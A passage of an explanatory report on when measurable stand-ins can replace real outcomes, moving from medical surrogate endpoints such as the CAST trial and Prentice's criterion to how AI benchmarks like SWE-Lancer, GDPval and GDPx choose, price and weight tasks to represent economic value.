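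## When can a measurable stand-in replace the real outcome?

A simulated bank balance and a short trading contest both give quick results that people use to predict slower ones. Medical statisticians call such a quick measure a surrogate. They have studied surrogates since the 1980s because survival, the outcome that matters most in many drug trials, can take a decade to observe, while a blood test takes a day. They have set out the conditions a surrogate must meet before it can replace the real outcome, and their best-known example is a trial in which the surrogate was misleading.

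### The CAST trial

People who have survived a heart attack often have extra, irregular heartbeats, and those who have many are more likely to die suddenly. By the 1980s there were drugs that suppressed the extra beats, and many doctors expected them to save lives. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether they did. It randomly assigned patients to a drug or a placebo only after confirming that the drug suppressed their extra beats, so the drug had already improved the surrogate in everyone who entered the comparison.

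Journal Watch, a digest of medical research, reports the final results for two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on either drug (8.3%) had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%). The investigators stopped both drugs early.

| Cause of death | Drug (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Irregular heartbeat | 43 | 16 |
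| Other heart problems | 17 | 5 |
| Causes outside the heart | 3 | 5 |
| Total | 63 | 26 |

Most of the extra deaths came from irregular heartbeats, which the drugs ought to have prevented. The investigators could not explain how the drugs caused these deaths. Anyone who had looked only at the heartbeat recordings would have judged both drugs successful.

Outright reversals like this are less common than exaggeration. *Surrogate endpoints in trials*, a call for better reporting, finds that trials whose main outcome is a surrogate overstate a treatment's benefits by more than 40%. It also describes rosiglitazone, a diabetes drug that regulators approved in 1999 and 2000 because it lowered blood sugar. Larger and longer studies later found that it did not reduce cardiovascular risk and that it increased hospital admissions for heart failure.

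### Prentice's criterion

In 1989 the biostatistician Ross Prentice proposed a formal definition of a good surrogate. As Weir and Taylor (2022), in *Informed decision‐making*, explain, he required that a test of whether the treatment affects the surrogate should also be a valid test of whether it affects the real outcome. Write *T* for the treatment, *S* for the surrogate and *Y* for the real outcome. The main condition is then:

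P(*Y* | *S*, *T*) = P(*Y* | *S*)

A treated and an untreated patient with the same surrogate value *S* must have the same probability of each outcome *Y*. Prentice also required that *S* help predict *Y*, and that when the treatment changes *S*, the average outcome also changes.

In CAST, the drugs reduced the extra beats, but the drug group had more than twice as many deaths as the placebo group. If fewer beats had meant a lower risk of death regardless of treatment, the drug group would have had fewer deaths, so the criterion cannot have held.

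A stand-in *S* can fail to replace the real outcome *Y* in two main ways. First, the treatment may affect *Y* without going through *S*, as when a drug suppresses extra heartbeats but is also toxic to the heart. Second, *S* and *Y* may share a cause. A badly damaged heart could produce both extra beats and an early death. The extra beats would then predict death accurately, but removing them would not repair the damage.

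The criterion is also hard to verify because it requires an exact equality. A trial that finds no leftover effect of treatment may have had too few patients to detect one. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)*, a reporting guideline, calls Prentice's criteria conceptually important but "of limited usefulness in practice".

### The surrogate paradox in numbers

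A treatment can improve a surrogate that is associated with better outcomes and still make outcomes worse. Statisticians call this the surrogate paradox. For example, a news site that wants to keep its subscribers might show 1,000 of them frequent pop-ups urging them to sign up for a newsletter, and show another 1,000 no pop-ups. The surrogate is signing up for the newsletter, and the real outcome is still subscribing to the site a year later.

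| | No pop-ups | Pop-ups |
|---|---|---|
| Signed up for the newsletter | 200 | 400 |
| Signed up and stayed a year | 180 (90%) | 280 (70%) |
| Did not sign up but stayed | 400 of 800 (50%) | 270 of 600 (45%) |
| Everyone who stayed | 580 (58%) | 550 (55%) |

The pop-ups doubled the sign-ups, and in both groups people who signed up were much more likely to stay. An analyst who knew only the first column would apply its rates to the 400 sign-ups and 600 others, and forecast that 400 × 0.9 + 600 × 0.5 = 660 people would stay. Only 550 did, fewer than without pop-ups.

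Both of Prentice's problems occur here. The 200 people who signed up without prompting were enthusiasts, and their enthusiasm explains both the sign-up and the loyalty. The pop-ups brought in another 200 people who were no keener than the rest, and half of them stayed, as they would have without the pop-ups. This shared cause alone would have left the total at 580, with none of the forecast gain. The pop-ups also annoyed the 600 people who kept dismissing them, and the share of them who stayed fell from 50% to 45%. That effect bypasses the surrogate and loses the site another 30 subscribers.

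The paradox can occur even if the newsletter helps. If signing up had raised the lukewarm subscribers' chance of staying from 50% to 52%, four more would have stayed, and the total of 554 would still be below 580. *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) explains more generally that a treatment can improve the surrogate on average, and the surrogate can improve the outcome on average, while the treatment still does harm. Even without annoyance or shared causes, this can happen if the treatment improves the surrogate in people who don't benefit from that and worsens it in people who would. For instance, pop-ups might persuade only people who gain nothing from a newsletter to sign up, and put off those who would have enjoyed it.

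*Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) lists three conditions that rule out the paradox when all of them hold. Higher values of the surrogate must go with better outcomes in each group. The treatment must raise the surrogate. Among people with the same surrogate value, those who received the treatment must do better than those who did not. The news site meets the first two conditions but fails the third, because the treated group did worse in both comparisons (70% against 90%, and 45% against 50%). However, the site could compare those percentages only after a year, and the surrogate was meant to avoid that wait.

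Much of the later research is about avoiding this problem. *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers* (2026) reviews several attempts, including conditions that researchers can check against data and limits on how many individuals a treatment may harm while their surrogate improves.

### The surrogate index

The economists Susan Athey, Raj Chetty and Guido Imbens and the statistician Hyunseung Kang proposed a different remedy, which is to combine many short-run measures into one prediction. Their surrogate index takes three steps. The analyst first finds older data that record several short-run measures *S*, background facts *X* such as age, and the long-run outcome *Y* for the same people. From these data the analyst estimates the average outcome for each combination:

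*μ*(*s*, *x*) = E[*Y* | *S* = *s*, *X* = *x*]

The analyst then runs a new experiment only long enough to observe *S* and uses *μ* to predict each participant's long-run outcome. The estimated long-run effect is the average prediction in the treated group minus the average in the untreated group.

*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) sets out the method's three assumptions. First, no hidden factor may influence both who receives the treatment and how they fare. Random assignment ensures this. Second, all the short-run measures and background facts, taken together, must satisfy Prentice's condition. Third, the relationship between the short-run measures and the outcome must be the same in the new experiment as in the old data.

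Adding measures makes Prentice's condition more plausible. The news site could also track how often people open the newsletter and complain about pop-ups, and both would help expose the problem in the example. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) explains that even if extra measures capture every route by which the treatment affects the outcome, an unrecorded cause of both the measures and the outcome, such as enthusiasm, can still distort the prediction. The index will then overstate the long-run effect.

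Athey and colleagues tried the method on nine years of data from a California job-training programme that had assigned welfare recipients to training at random. The index could have estimated the programme's effect on average employment over all nine years using employment rates from only the first year and a half. Its standard error was 35% smaller than that of the estimate from the full data. The index is more precise because it discards ups and downs in later employment that the early measures do not predict. If Prentice's condition is false, though, some of what it discards is a real effect of the treatment, and the estimate is wrong despite its smaller standard error.

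Job training is also a favourable case because the surrogate and the outcome are both employment, measured at different times. But an early measure of the same outcome can still be a poor surrogate. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) compared short-run measures with the revenue a company actually received over 18 months. After the first month, a surrogate index gave estimates of the average effect that were indistinguishable from those based on the full 18 months. The study also used early data to decide which customers the company should target. Rules tuned directly on revenue from the first one to six months did not detectably beat the company's existing practice. For that company, early revenue was a poor guide to which customers would bring in revenue later, and an agent's first weeks of sales may also be a poor forecast of its year.

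### Evidence from many past experiments

*Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* (Buyse, Saad and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes two relationships between a surrogate and survival, and shows how much they can differ. Individual-level surrogacy means that patients who do better on the surrogate live longer, which a single trial can show. Trial-level surrogacy means that treatments that improve the surrogate more also extend life more. A single trial cannot show this because it provides only one treatment effect.

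For example, some breast cancer patients receive drugs before surgery, and in some of them the surgeon then finds no remaining tumour. Across 12 trials with 11,955 patients, those whose tumour had disappeared suffered relapses and similar events at less than half the rate of the others. In a comparison between whole trials, however, a treatment's effect on tumour disappearance explained only 3% of the variation in its effect on those later events (*R*² = 0.03). A doctor could therefore use tumour disappearance to tell a patient how she was likely to fare, but a drug company could hardly use it to tell whether its new drug was better.

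Other surrogates pass both tests. In a different group of breast cancer patients, treatment's effect on the time until the cancer returned or the patient died explained 85% of the variation in its effect on survival. Using that surrogate could roughly halve the length of a trial. But such a relationship can weaken as medicine changes. In advanced colorectal cancer, the *R*² between a treatment's effect on tumour progression and its effect on survival was 0.98 in ten early trials, but 0.46 in a later analysis of 22 trials. Buyse and colleagues link the decline to better treatments for patients whose cancer had progressed, which made survival depend less on the first drug.

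Technology companies can study trial-level surrogacy more easily than doctors because they run so many experiments. In an A/B test, a company assigns users at random to two versions of a product and compares what they do. Netflix researchers have used 200 such tests to evaluate the surrogate index as a decision-making tool. *Many Hands Make Light Work* (2026), a collaboration with the delivery company DoorDash, also tries to infer long-term effects from a large collection of experiments.

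A company with an archive of past tests can check whether short-run changes in each metric were followed by the long-run result. The simplest way to use this record is to take the short-run effect on a metric, perhaps multiplied by a conversion factor, as the forecast of the long-run effect on the same metric. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026), a study of industry practice, calls this an "autosurrogate". If long-run effects on spending have usually been half as large as first-month effects, a 4% rise in the first month becomes a forecast of 2%.

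With several metrics to choose from, the company has to trade sensitivity, meaning how often a metric detects a change, against agreement with the long-run result. The figures in this table are invented, based on the assumption that a metric is equally likely to match the direction of the long-run result whether or not it detects a change.

| Metric | Detects a change | Points the same way as long-run revenue | Right call | Wrong call | No call |
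|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-run revenue itself | 20% | 100% | 20% | 0% | 80% |
| Repeat purchases | 70% | 90% | 63% | 7% | 30% |
| Clicks | 95% | 60% | 57% | 38% | 5% |

Revenue is never misleading here, but it is so noisy that the company usually learns nothing from it. Clicks nearly always produce a result, but about two in five of those results are wrong. Repeat purchases are the best choice for most purposes, though a company that could be ruined by one bad decision might prefer to wait for revenue. None of the three is worse than another at both detecting changes and agreeing with revenue, so all three are Pareto-optimal. A metric that detected 60% of changes and agreed with revenue 55% of the time would not be, because repeat purchases do better on both measures. The best choice also depends on the size of the experiment, since with many more users revenue would detect more changes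 and the case for a substitute would be weaker.

Past experiments can also make a metric look better than it is. Random assignment never produces two identical groups. If one group happens to contain more heavy users, it will show both more clicks and more spending, even when the product change did nothing. Across hundreds of tests of useless changes, the measured effects on clicks and spending would rise and fall together. The measured covariance, a statistic for how far two quantities move together, is the sum of two parts:

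covariance of measured effects = covariance of true effects + covariance of noise

To isolate the covariance of true effects, the analyst can estimate the noise from differences between users within each test and subtract it. Alternatively, the analyst can measure clicks in one random half of the users and spending in the other, so that the same heavy users cannot affect both.

### A new AI model as a treatment

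We can apply this theory to AI by treating a business's switch from an old model to a new one as the treatment *T*. The model's score on a proxy evaluation is *S*, and the business result, such as a year's profit, is *Y*. Under Prentice's criterion, if two models have the same score, the choice between them doesn't affect profit.

That condition is hard to meet because a model can affect profit in many ways that its score does not capture. It may be slower or more expensive than its rival, or make rarer but costlier mistakes. A test may also leave out the skill that the business most needs, as Vending-Bench leaves out finding customers. The third kind of failure, improvement on tasks the business doesn't need, seems likely too. For example, a model's score may rise because it has become better at tax questions, which doesn't help a florist who wanted it for deliveries.

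A correlation between models' scores and their success in the market doesn't establish the criterion, though evaluators often defend a proxy this way, for instance by showing that gains on GDPval go along with greater use. Suppose a developer releases one model a year, with scores of 20, 40, 60 and 80, while the average customer's yearly profit from using them goes from $10,000 to $20,000, $30,000 and $40,000. Scores and profits would correlate perfectly even if profits rose only because the developer cut its prices each year and customers learned how to use AI. In that case, raising the score from 80 to 100 and changing nothing else would add nothing to anyone's profit. Time is the shared cause here, just as enthusiasm was on the news site, and almost everything about AI models has improved with time.

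The correlation could still be useful for forecasting. Buyse and colleagues point out that a strong relationship between treatment effects helps with prediction even if the surrogate does not cause the outcome. If the next model arrives with another price cut and more experienced customers, the old trend may well continue. The correlation is less reliable for a model that differs from its predecessors in some new way, just as past cancer trials are a weak guide to a drug with a new mechanism. It is also less reliable once developers start training towards the test, a problem known as Goodhart's law.

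Another complication, which Buyse and colleagues consider arguably the most important in medicine, is that doctors see the surrogate and act on it. If a patient's tumour has not disappeared, they give stronger treatment after surgery, which can cancel the difference the first drug made. Similarly, a manager who reads that an AI model scores badly may have staff check all its work, but let a high-scoring model run unsupervised. The two models might then produce equal profits although one is much better. An evaluator who looked only at profits would conclude that the score was meaningless.

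A sound test would compare changes in the score with changes in profit, following the cancer researchers' approach. A company would randomly assign its customers or staff to the old model or the new one and measure how much the score and the profit each changed. Other companies would do the same with other pairs of models, and the evaluator would check whether bigger gains in score brought bigger gains in profit. With enough pairs, the evaluator could work out what Weir and Taylor call a surrogate threshold effect, the smallest gain in the surrogate from which one can conclude that the real outcome would improve too. A buyer might learn, for example, that a gain of less than ten points on some benchmark is no reason to expect higher profits.

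The difficulty is the number of pairs. A company with a million users can measure the effect of one switch very precisely, but it still has only one switch. Models from the same developer also resemble one another, so they provide less evidence than their number suggests. A standard correction for clustered data gives a rough idea of how much less:

effective number = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*<sub>S</sub> × *ρ*<sub>Y</sub>)

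Here *n* is the number of models and *m* is the number in each family. The two *ρ* terms run from 0 to 1. The first measures how similar the scores are within a family, and the second measures how similar the business results are within a family after allowing for the scores. With 48 models in six families of eight, and both terms at 0.8, the effective number is 48 / 5.48, or about nine.

If the 48 models were independent, an observed correlation of 0.7 would have a 95% confidence interval from about 0.52 to 0.82. With nine independent models, the interval would run from about 0.07 to 0.93, so the real relationship could be anywhere from almost absent to almost perfect. Waiting for more models narrows the interval only slowly, and by the time a year's profits are known, the market that produced them may have changed as much as colorectal cancer treatment did.

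### Evidence on AI benchmarks

Researchers have begun to check AI benchmarks with the methods psychologists use for intelligence or personality tests. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Twenty-nine experts recorded how each benchmark's designers defined what they wanted to measure, chose their tasks and defended their conclusions.

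Just over half of the papers (53.4%) gave some evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to. The reviewers set a low bar for evidence, accepting, for example, a designer's suggestion that the tasks better reflected what users want. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and only 31.2% of the papers compared their benchmark with a more realistic setting. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, so in most papers a reader could not tell whether one model's lead over another was more than luck. Two reviewers coding the same paper agreed only moderately, so the percentages are less certain than they look. The reviewed papers all predate GDPval and Vending-Bench, which use more realistic work than most of the reviewed benchmarks.

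The choice of tasks can mislead even when every answer is marked correctly. Bean and colleagues give the example of questions from a mathematics exam that bans calculators. The examiners chose numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a good score would not show how well a model handles the awkward numbers in real accounts.

Tests of agents can also go wrong when designers create the tasks, simulate the people the agent deals with, or judge the results. Caban (2026) argues in *Measurement Without Validity* that losses at these stages multiply. A test that keeps 70% of the valid signal at the first stage, 80% at the second and 75% at the third keeps 42% overall. Caban presents this calculation as a heuristic, and nobody has measured all three numbers for a real benchmark. Failures at individual stages are better documented. In one set of airline-booking tasks, agents that did nothing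 passed 38% of the time. In a shopping test, an agent's success rate varied by up to nine percentage points depending on which model played the customer. The simulated customers also made agents look worse on hard tasks and better on moderately difficult ones than real customers did.

Another check is whether tests of the same ability agree with each other, and whether they agree more than tests of different abilities do. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. They dropped four on which the models were too close together to rank, and four whose results depended on answer formatting. They then compared the model rankings from the other 48.

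Safety benchmarks that were supposed to measure the same thing often agreed weakly or not at all. Ability benchmarks agreed well, but about as well across categories as within them. A model's rank on a knowledge test predicted its rank on a reasoning test roughly as well as another reasoning test did. These tests may all reflect general ability, which Desai and colleagues did not correct for. An evaluator therefore can't assume that a high score on "financial reasoning" reveals much about finance in particular.

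A shared scoring format predicted agreement between benchmarks more strongly than a shared subject did. In Desai and colleagues' statistical model of how closely pairs of benchmarks agreed, a shared format had a coefficient of 0.275 and a shared subject 0.138. When they classified formats only by whether the benchmark used an AI judge, a model that grades other models' work, the format coefficient rose to 0.526 and subject no longer predicted agreement. Two tests of office work that both use AI judges could therefore rank models alike because of the judging, so their agreement would be weak evidence that either test predicts what a customer would pay for.

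Comparing benchmarks with each other doesn't show whether any of them predicts something outside the test. Gevers and Daelemans (2026) come closer to testing this in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*. They ran 23 models from six families on four well-known tests of common sense and on corrected versions of each. They then checked whether the scores predicted performance on eight other tasks that need common sense, such as recognising sarcasm or working out what a person falsely believes.

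The scores were useful for only a few of the tasks. They best predicted performance on the false-belief task and on one about the physical consequences of actions, even for model families that the researchers had left out when fitting the predictions. Such predictions failed for sarcasm and for reading emotions in social situations. Among the 23 models, a model's rank shifted by an average of six places between a common-sense test and another task. A company that chose from the top three models on a common-sense benchmark would often have missed the best ones for its purpose.

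After Gevers and Daelemans controlled for a model's size, its family and its scores on unrelated tests, none of the remaining correlations was statistically significant. That could mean that the benchmarks mostly measure general ability, or that 23 models are too few to detect anything more specific. Removing bad questions from the benchmarks did not make them better predictors. For the false-belief task, one corrected benchmark had a correlation of 0.35, compared with 0.88 for the original.

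The eight tasks were themselves short tests with known answers, some with fewer than a hundred questions, and the models were older and smaller than today's leading ones. A business's profit should be harder to predict than scores on these tasks, because profit also depends on prices, customers and the people who use the model.

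## How are tasks chosen and priced so that a score stands for economic value?

Designers of economic benchmarks try to tie scores more closely to money than a common-sense quiz can by using tasks from work that people already do for pay. Some also put a price on each task. SWE-Lancer uses jobs that clients paid freelancers to do, GDPval starts from national statistics on output and wages, and GDPx relies on a forecast of which industries will bring in the most AI revenue.

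### Jobs that clients paid for

In February 2025 OpenAI asked whether a language model could earn $1 million as a freelance programmer. *Introducing the SWE-Lancer benchmark* (Miserendino, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes more than 1,400 software jobs from Upwork, a website where clients hire freelancers. The payouts total $1 million and average about $700 a job, ranging from $50 for a bug fix to $32,000 for a new feature.

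In the coding tasks, the model writes software and automated tests check whether it works. The Decoder describes a $1,000 job to fix users' profile pictures that differed from page to page. The test logs in, uploads a picture and views it from other accounts, much as a client would. In the management tasks, the model reads competing proposals for solving a problem and must pick the one the client's engineering manager chose. A model that succeeds gets credit for the job's full payout.

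Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best at launch, solving 26.2% of the coding tasks and 44.9% of the management tasks. On the public half of the benchmark it "earned" $208,050 of a possible $500,800, or 42%. Since that is well above its success rate in coding, much of the money probably came from the management tasks, where it chose between other people's proposals. Some of those choices may have been lucky, because a model picking at random from four proposals would be right a quarter of the time.

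These results are out of date, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet is several generations old. In July 2025, OpenAI also revised the dataset to remove the need for an internet connection, which had made scores vary. The later scores in OpenAI's technical reports on its models are therefore not directly comparable with the launch figures.

Clients paid the prices in SWE-Lancer, so no researcher had to guess what a job was worth. But no client hired the model, and it didn't have to find the job, win it against other bidders or ask the client what the request meant.

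### From GDP to 1,320 tasks

Patwardhan and colleagues chose the tasks in GDPval by narrowing the US economy to sectors, then occupations, then single tasks. They kept the nine sectors that each contributed more than 5% of US GDP in the second quarter of 2024, among them manufacturing, finance and government. Within each sector, they chose about five occupations with the largest total wages, counting only those in which the work was mostly digital. To decide which occupations qualified, they had GPT-4o label each occupation's tasks, as listed in the US Department of Labor's O\*NET database, as digital or not. Digital tasks had to make up at least 60% of the occupation, with important and frequent tasks counting for more. That left 44 occupations, whose workers together earn about $3 trillion a year.

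Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then drew on their own work to write 30 tasks for each occupation, 1,320 in all. Each task consists of a request, often with reference files, and the finished product the professional delivered. Other experts reviewed every task, usually about five times.

A task's price is the number of hours a professional needs to complete it, multiplied by the median hourly wage in that occupation. Eight hours of work at $45 an hour would count as $360. The average price across the full set is $391, but half the tasks are worth less than $148 and the most expensive is worth $32,029.

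At launch in September 2025, experts compared AI and human work on 220 of the tasks without being told which was which. They rated the work of the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, as good as or better than the professional's in 47.6% of comparisons.

GDP determines which occupations are in the test, but each contributes the same number of tasks, so a small occupation counts as much as a large one. The win-or-tie rate also doesn't weight tasks by price, so the 47.6% is a share of comparisons. The corresponding share of wages could be quite different.

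### Following the expected revenue

In *GDPx*, published by the research newsletter SemiAnalysis, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) say it is a mistake to build a benchmark from shares of GDP or a list of occupations. They expect the first trillion dollars of AI revenue to come from a few sectors where the most capable models bring large returns. Their benchmark therefore covers eleven domains, including chip design, cybersecurity, biology, finance, law and AI research, and deliberately leaves out government, real estate and insurance.

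SemiAnalysis developed the 206 tasks on its *GDPx* leaderboard with 14 specialist companies. In November 2026 Claude Opus 5.5 had the top score, 12.0%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon with 10.9% and GPT-6 Astra with 9.6%. Kan and colleagues wanted a test at the frontier, and they mention making tasks that leading models solve less than 20% of the time, so the top score doesn't mean that AI can do only 12% of the valuable work in these fields. Nearly every model scores zero on the finance and law tasks, so at present those two domains can't be used to compare models.

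Safety measures also lower some scores. Several developers run classifiers, programs that block dangerous requests, which sometimes stop a model from attempting tasks in cybersecurity, biology or alignment (the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend). Whether that should count against the model depends on how the score will be used. A security firm that would face the same blocks cares about the score with the classifiers on, while someone who wants to know what the model can do should set those domains aside, as SemiAnalysis does in a second ranking.

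An investor or developer who wants to know where the next model will sell may well learn more from a few lucrative fields than from an average over the economy. But the choice of fields depends on a forecast. If insurers turn out to be heavy buyers of AI, GDPx will have missed them, and its scores would not reveal the error. AI companies' revenue is also a different target from created value, since a cheap model could do a great deal of good in government offices while earning its developer very little.

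*JobBench* (2026) selects tasks by what experts in each job say they most want to delegate, rather than by expected monetary value. Filling out a tedious form might rank high by this measure even though the time it takes is worth only a few dollars.

### How much should each task count?

Suppose a benchmark contains nine jobs priced at $100 and one priced at $9,100, and an agent completes only the nine $100 jobs. It scores 90% if every job counts equally, but 9% if jobs are weighted by price, because it completed $900 of the $10,000 worth of work.

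To see when the two scores diverge, let *s* be 1 for each job the agent completes and 0 for each job it fails, and let *p* be the job's price. Then:

score by value = score by count + Cov(*p*, *s*) / average price

The covariance, Cov(*p*, *s*), is negative when the agent tends to fail the expensive jobs. In the example it is −$810 and the average price is $1,000, so the score by value is 0.90 − 0.81 = 0.09. If success were uncorrelated with price, the two scores would be equal.

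In GDPval, models won most often on tasks that take a professional less than two hours, and their win rates fell steadily as the tasks got longer. Longer tasks have higher prices, so a value-weighted score would probably have been lower than the published one.

Weighting by value has a statistical cost, because a few expensive tasks then dominate the result. A standard approximation for the number of equally weighted tasks that would give the same precision is:

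effective number = (sum of prices)² / (sum of squared prices)

For the ten jobs above, the effective number of tasks is 1.2, so the score depends almost entirely on the $9,100 job. For GDPval's full set of 1,320 tasks, the published average and spread of prices imply an effective number of about 110. Weighting by price would make the margin of error about three and a half times as wide, and the most expensive task would account for 6% of the total.

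A price also doesn't show how often a job comes up. A company that has a thousand $100 jobs for every $9,100 job spends 92% of its money on the small ones, so an agent that can do only those would be very useful to it. To represent spending in a whole economy, an evaluator would have to multiply each task's price by how many times a year people do that kind of task. Wage data give a rough total for each occupation but don't show how that total divides among its tasks.

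### What the price leaves out

Even a well-weighted score in dollars measures neither earned money nor created value. SWE-Lancer's payouts are prices, with no deduction for the cost of running the model and finding clients, and they don't show what the work was worth to the client. A client who paid $1,000 to have profile pictures fixed may have valued the repair at $1,100 or $20,000.

GDPval estimates a task's price from the wages an employer pays for the work, not from what buyers pay for the result. A spreadsheet that takes four hours at $40 an hour counts as $160, whether it prevents a $50,000 fine or nobody opens it. If professionals work slowly, the price goes up. Patwardhan and colleagues also point out that their experts were more experienced than the median worker, so the median wage probably understates what such people would charge.

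A price based on wages is still useful because it shows how much AI could save. Suppose a piece of work is worth *v* to an employer, costs *H* when a person does it and costs *M* when a model does it equally well. Created value rises from *v* − *H* to *v* − *M*, a gain of *H* − *M*. The unknown *v* cancels out, so an evaluator doesn't need to know it.

Pricing a task by what people are paid to do it only works for jobs that the employer would have paid for anyway. If a report is worth $100 to a company and a person would charge $160 to write it, the company won't buy it. A model that writes the report for $10 then creates $90 of value. No payment record or wage statistic includes this job, so a benchmark built from paid work won't include it. Some of AI's benefits may come from work like this, which nobody does today because a person would charge more than it is worth.

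### When is it worth trying the model?

The saving of *H* − *M* assumes that the model's work is good. In practice, somebody has to check it and redo it if it isn't. Let *R* be the cost of the review and *w* the probability that the work passes. The expected cost of trying the model once is:

*M* + *R* + (1 − *w*) × *H*

The employer pays for the model and the review every time, and for the professional only when the model fails. Trying the model is worthwhile if this is less than *H*, which simplifies to:

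*w* > (*M* + *R*) / *H*

Patwardhan and colleagues report that a professional's work on the 220 tasks cost $361 on average and a review cost $86. Experts took 109 minutes to judge a deliverable for the first time, which accounts for the review cost. GPT-5's own work cost about 76 cents, so the break-even point is $86.76 / $361, or 24%.

| Model | Win rate | Times cheaper than a professional, before review | Expected cost with review and redoing | Saving per task |
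|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 5,172 | $402 | −$41 |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 1,265 | $342 | $19 |
| o3 | 35.2% | 480 | $321 | $40 |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 474 | $307 | $54 |

GPT-4o was by far the cheapest model, but using it would have raised costs. GPT-5 cost 1/474 as much as a professional, but using it would have saved only 15%, because almost all of the expense lies in checking and redoing its work. Making GPT-5 free would save another 76 cents per task, while halving the review time would save $43. Even a very good model saves little when checking its work takes nearly as long as doing the task.

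Under this rule, equal gains in score can also differ in value. For these tasks, an improvement from 10% to 20% is worth nothing to an employer, who would still be better off not using the model. An improvement from 30% to 40% saves $36 per task.

An average win rate can obscure possible savings, though. Suppose GPT-5's 39% came from winning 78% of the time on half the tasks and never on the other half. An employer who could tell the two halves apart would try the model only on the first half and save about $195 on each of those tasks, or $97 averaged over all tasks. A breakdown of the score by type of task can therefore be more useful to a buyer than the score itself.

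If the first attempt fails, the employer could also ask the model to try again. Patwardhan and colleagues calculate that GPT-5 would cut costs by a factor of 1.63 with unlimited attempts, compared with 1.18 for a single attempt. They assume a 39% chance of success on every attempt. But a task the model has already failed is probably one of its harder ones, so another attempt is less likely to succeed. In the extreme case, where the model always succeeds on 39% of tasks and never on the rest, a second attempt would raise the expected cost from $307 to $360 and eliminate nearly all of the saving. However, as Patwardhan and colleagues note, a person can improve the instructions after each failure and gets faster at reviewing, so real second attempts may go better than the first.

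The 39% also reflects a strict standard, since the model has to do better than an experienced professional. When other experts reviewed cases GPT-5 had lost, their most common verdict was "acceptable but subpar", and they rated only about 29% as bad or catastrophic. If that proportion holds for all of its losses, about 18% of its work was unfit for use. An employer who accepted everything else would have an expected cost of about $150 per task. But the work would be worth less to its users, so the saving would overstate the gain.

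Reviewers also miss mistakes. Suppose that a share *e* of the AI work that passes review contains an error that later costs *L*, and that the same is true of a share *h* of professionals' work. Trying the model is then worthwhile if:

*w* > (*M* + *R*) / (*H* − (*e* − *h*) × *L*)

Only the difference between the two error rates matters, because the employer would have suffered some errors anyway. If AI work has two more such errors per hundred jobs and each costs $5,000, the break-even win rate rises from 24% to 33%, and GPT-5's saving falls from $54 to $15. The saving disappears at about $6,900 per error, and above about $13,700 no win rate would be high enough to break even.

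Nobody has measured *e* and *h* for GDPval's tasks, and Patwardhan and colleagues leave the cost of catastrophic mistakes out of their estimates. They do report that experts rated about 3% of GPT-5's losses, or roughly 2% of everything it produced, as catastrophic, for example because the work insulted a customer or gave a wrong diagnosis. The original graders had preferred the professional's version in these cases, so a careful reviewer would probably have rejected most of this work, though a hurried one might not have.

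### How much of the economy do the benchmarks cover?

A score can stand for economic value only in the kinds of work the test includes. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues, 2026) matched 43 agent benchmarks, containing 72,342 tasks, to the occupations in O\*NET. GPT-5 did the matching, and a hand check of 90 examples found about 90% agreement.

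Most of the benchmark tasks are in computing and mathematics, which employs 7.6% of American workers. Management accounts for 1.4% of the tasks although 88% of its work is digital, and law accounts for 0.3% although 70% of its work is digital. The benchmarks concentrate on finding information and using computers, and largely neglect working with other people, which is part of almost every job. Wang and colleagues think designers choose tasks for convenience, favoring work that is easy to describe in a prompt and easy to check.

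GDPval had the broadest coverage of the 43 benchmarks, with tasks from 11 of the 23 groups of occupations, while SWE-Lancer had tasks from two. But a single task is enough for a group to count as covered. With finer units, GDPval's coverage looks very different:

| What one counts | Covered by GDPval | Share |
|---|---|---|
| General work activities, such as getting information | 26 of 41 | 63% |
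| Groups of occupations | 11 of 23 | 48% |
| O\*NET tasks in Patwardhan and colleagues' count | 208 of 1,470 | 14% |
| Occupations | 44 of 1,016 | 4% |

None of these shares is wrong, but a reader who sees only one could think GDPval covers much of the economy or very little of it. The counts of activities and tasks use only the 220 public tasks, so the full set may cover more.

Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* uses a stricter standard, counting an O\*NET task as covered only if at least five benchmark prompts correspond to it. Across 29 benchmarks, 924 of 18,797 tasks met this standard, spread over 208 of 923 occupations. Mercor, which also produces benchmarks, estimates that Americans spend 90% of their working hours on tasks with little or no coverage.

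That figure probably exaggerates the gap. Mercor says its list of benchmarks is incomplete and so must understate coverage. It also capped the number of benchmarks in each field and left out those that leading models have already mastered. The share of hours relies on a language model's estimates of how long workers spend on each task. Much of the remaining time presumably goes to physical work, which no test of office software could cover. Mercor also makes benchmarks, so it has an interest in finding that more are needed.

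Mercor's map is more informative about which office jobs benchmark designers overlook. Its benchmarks include many of lawyers' tasks but few of those done by legal secretaries or court clerks, although AI could help with these about as much. In general, a task is more likely to be covered if total wages in its occupation are high. GDPval's selection rule also favors occupations with high total wages, so adding more benchmarks like it would leave the many smaller, middle-income occupations untested.

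### Filling the gaps with synthetic tasks

*Economic Evaluations of Language Models* (Wan, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2026) presents EconEvals, a suite that spans all 1,016 occupations and the 2,087 detailed work activities that O\*NET assigns to them, such as maintaining medical records.

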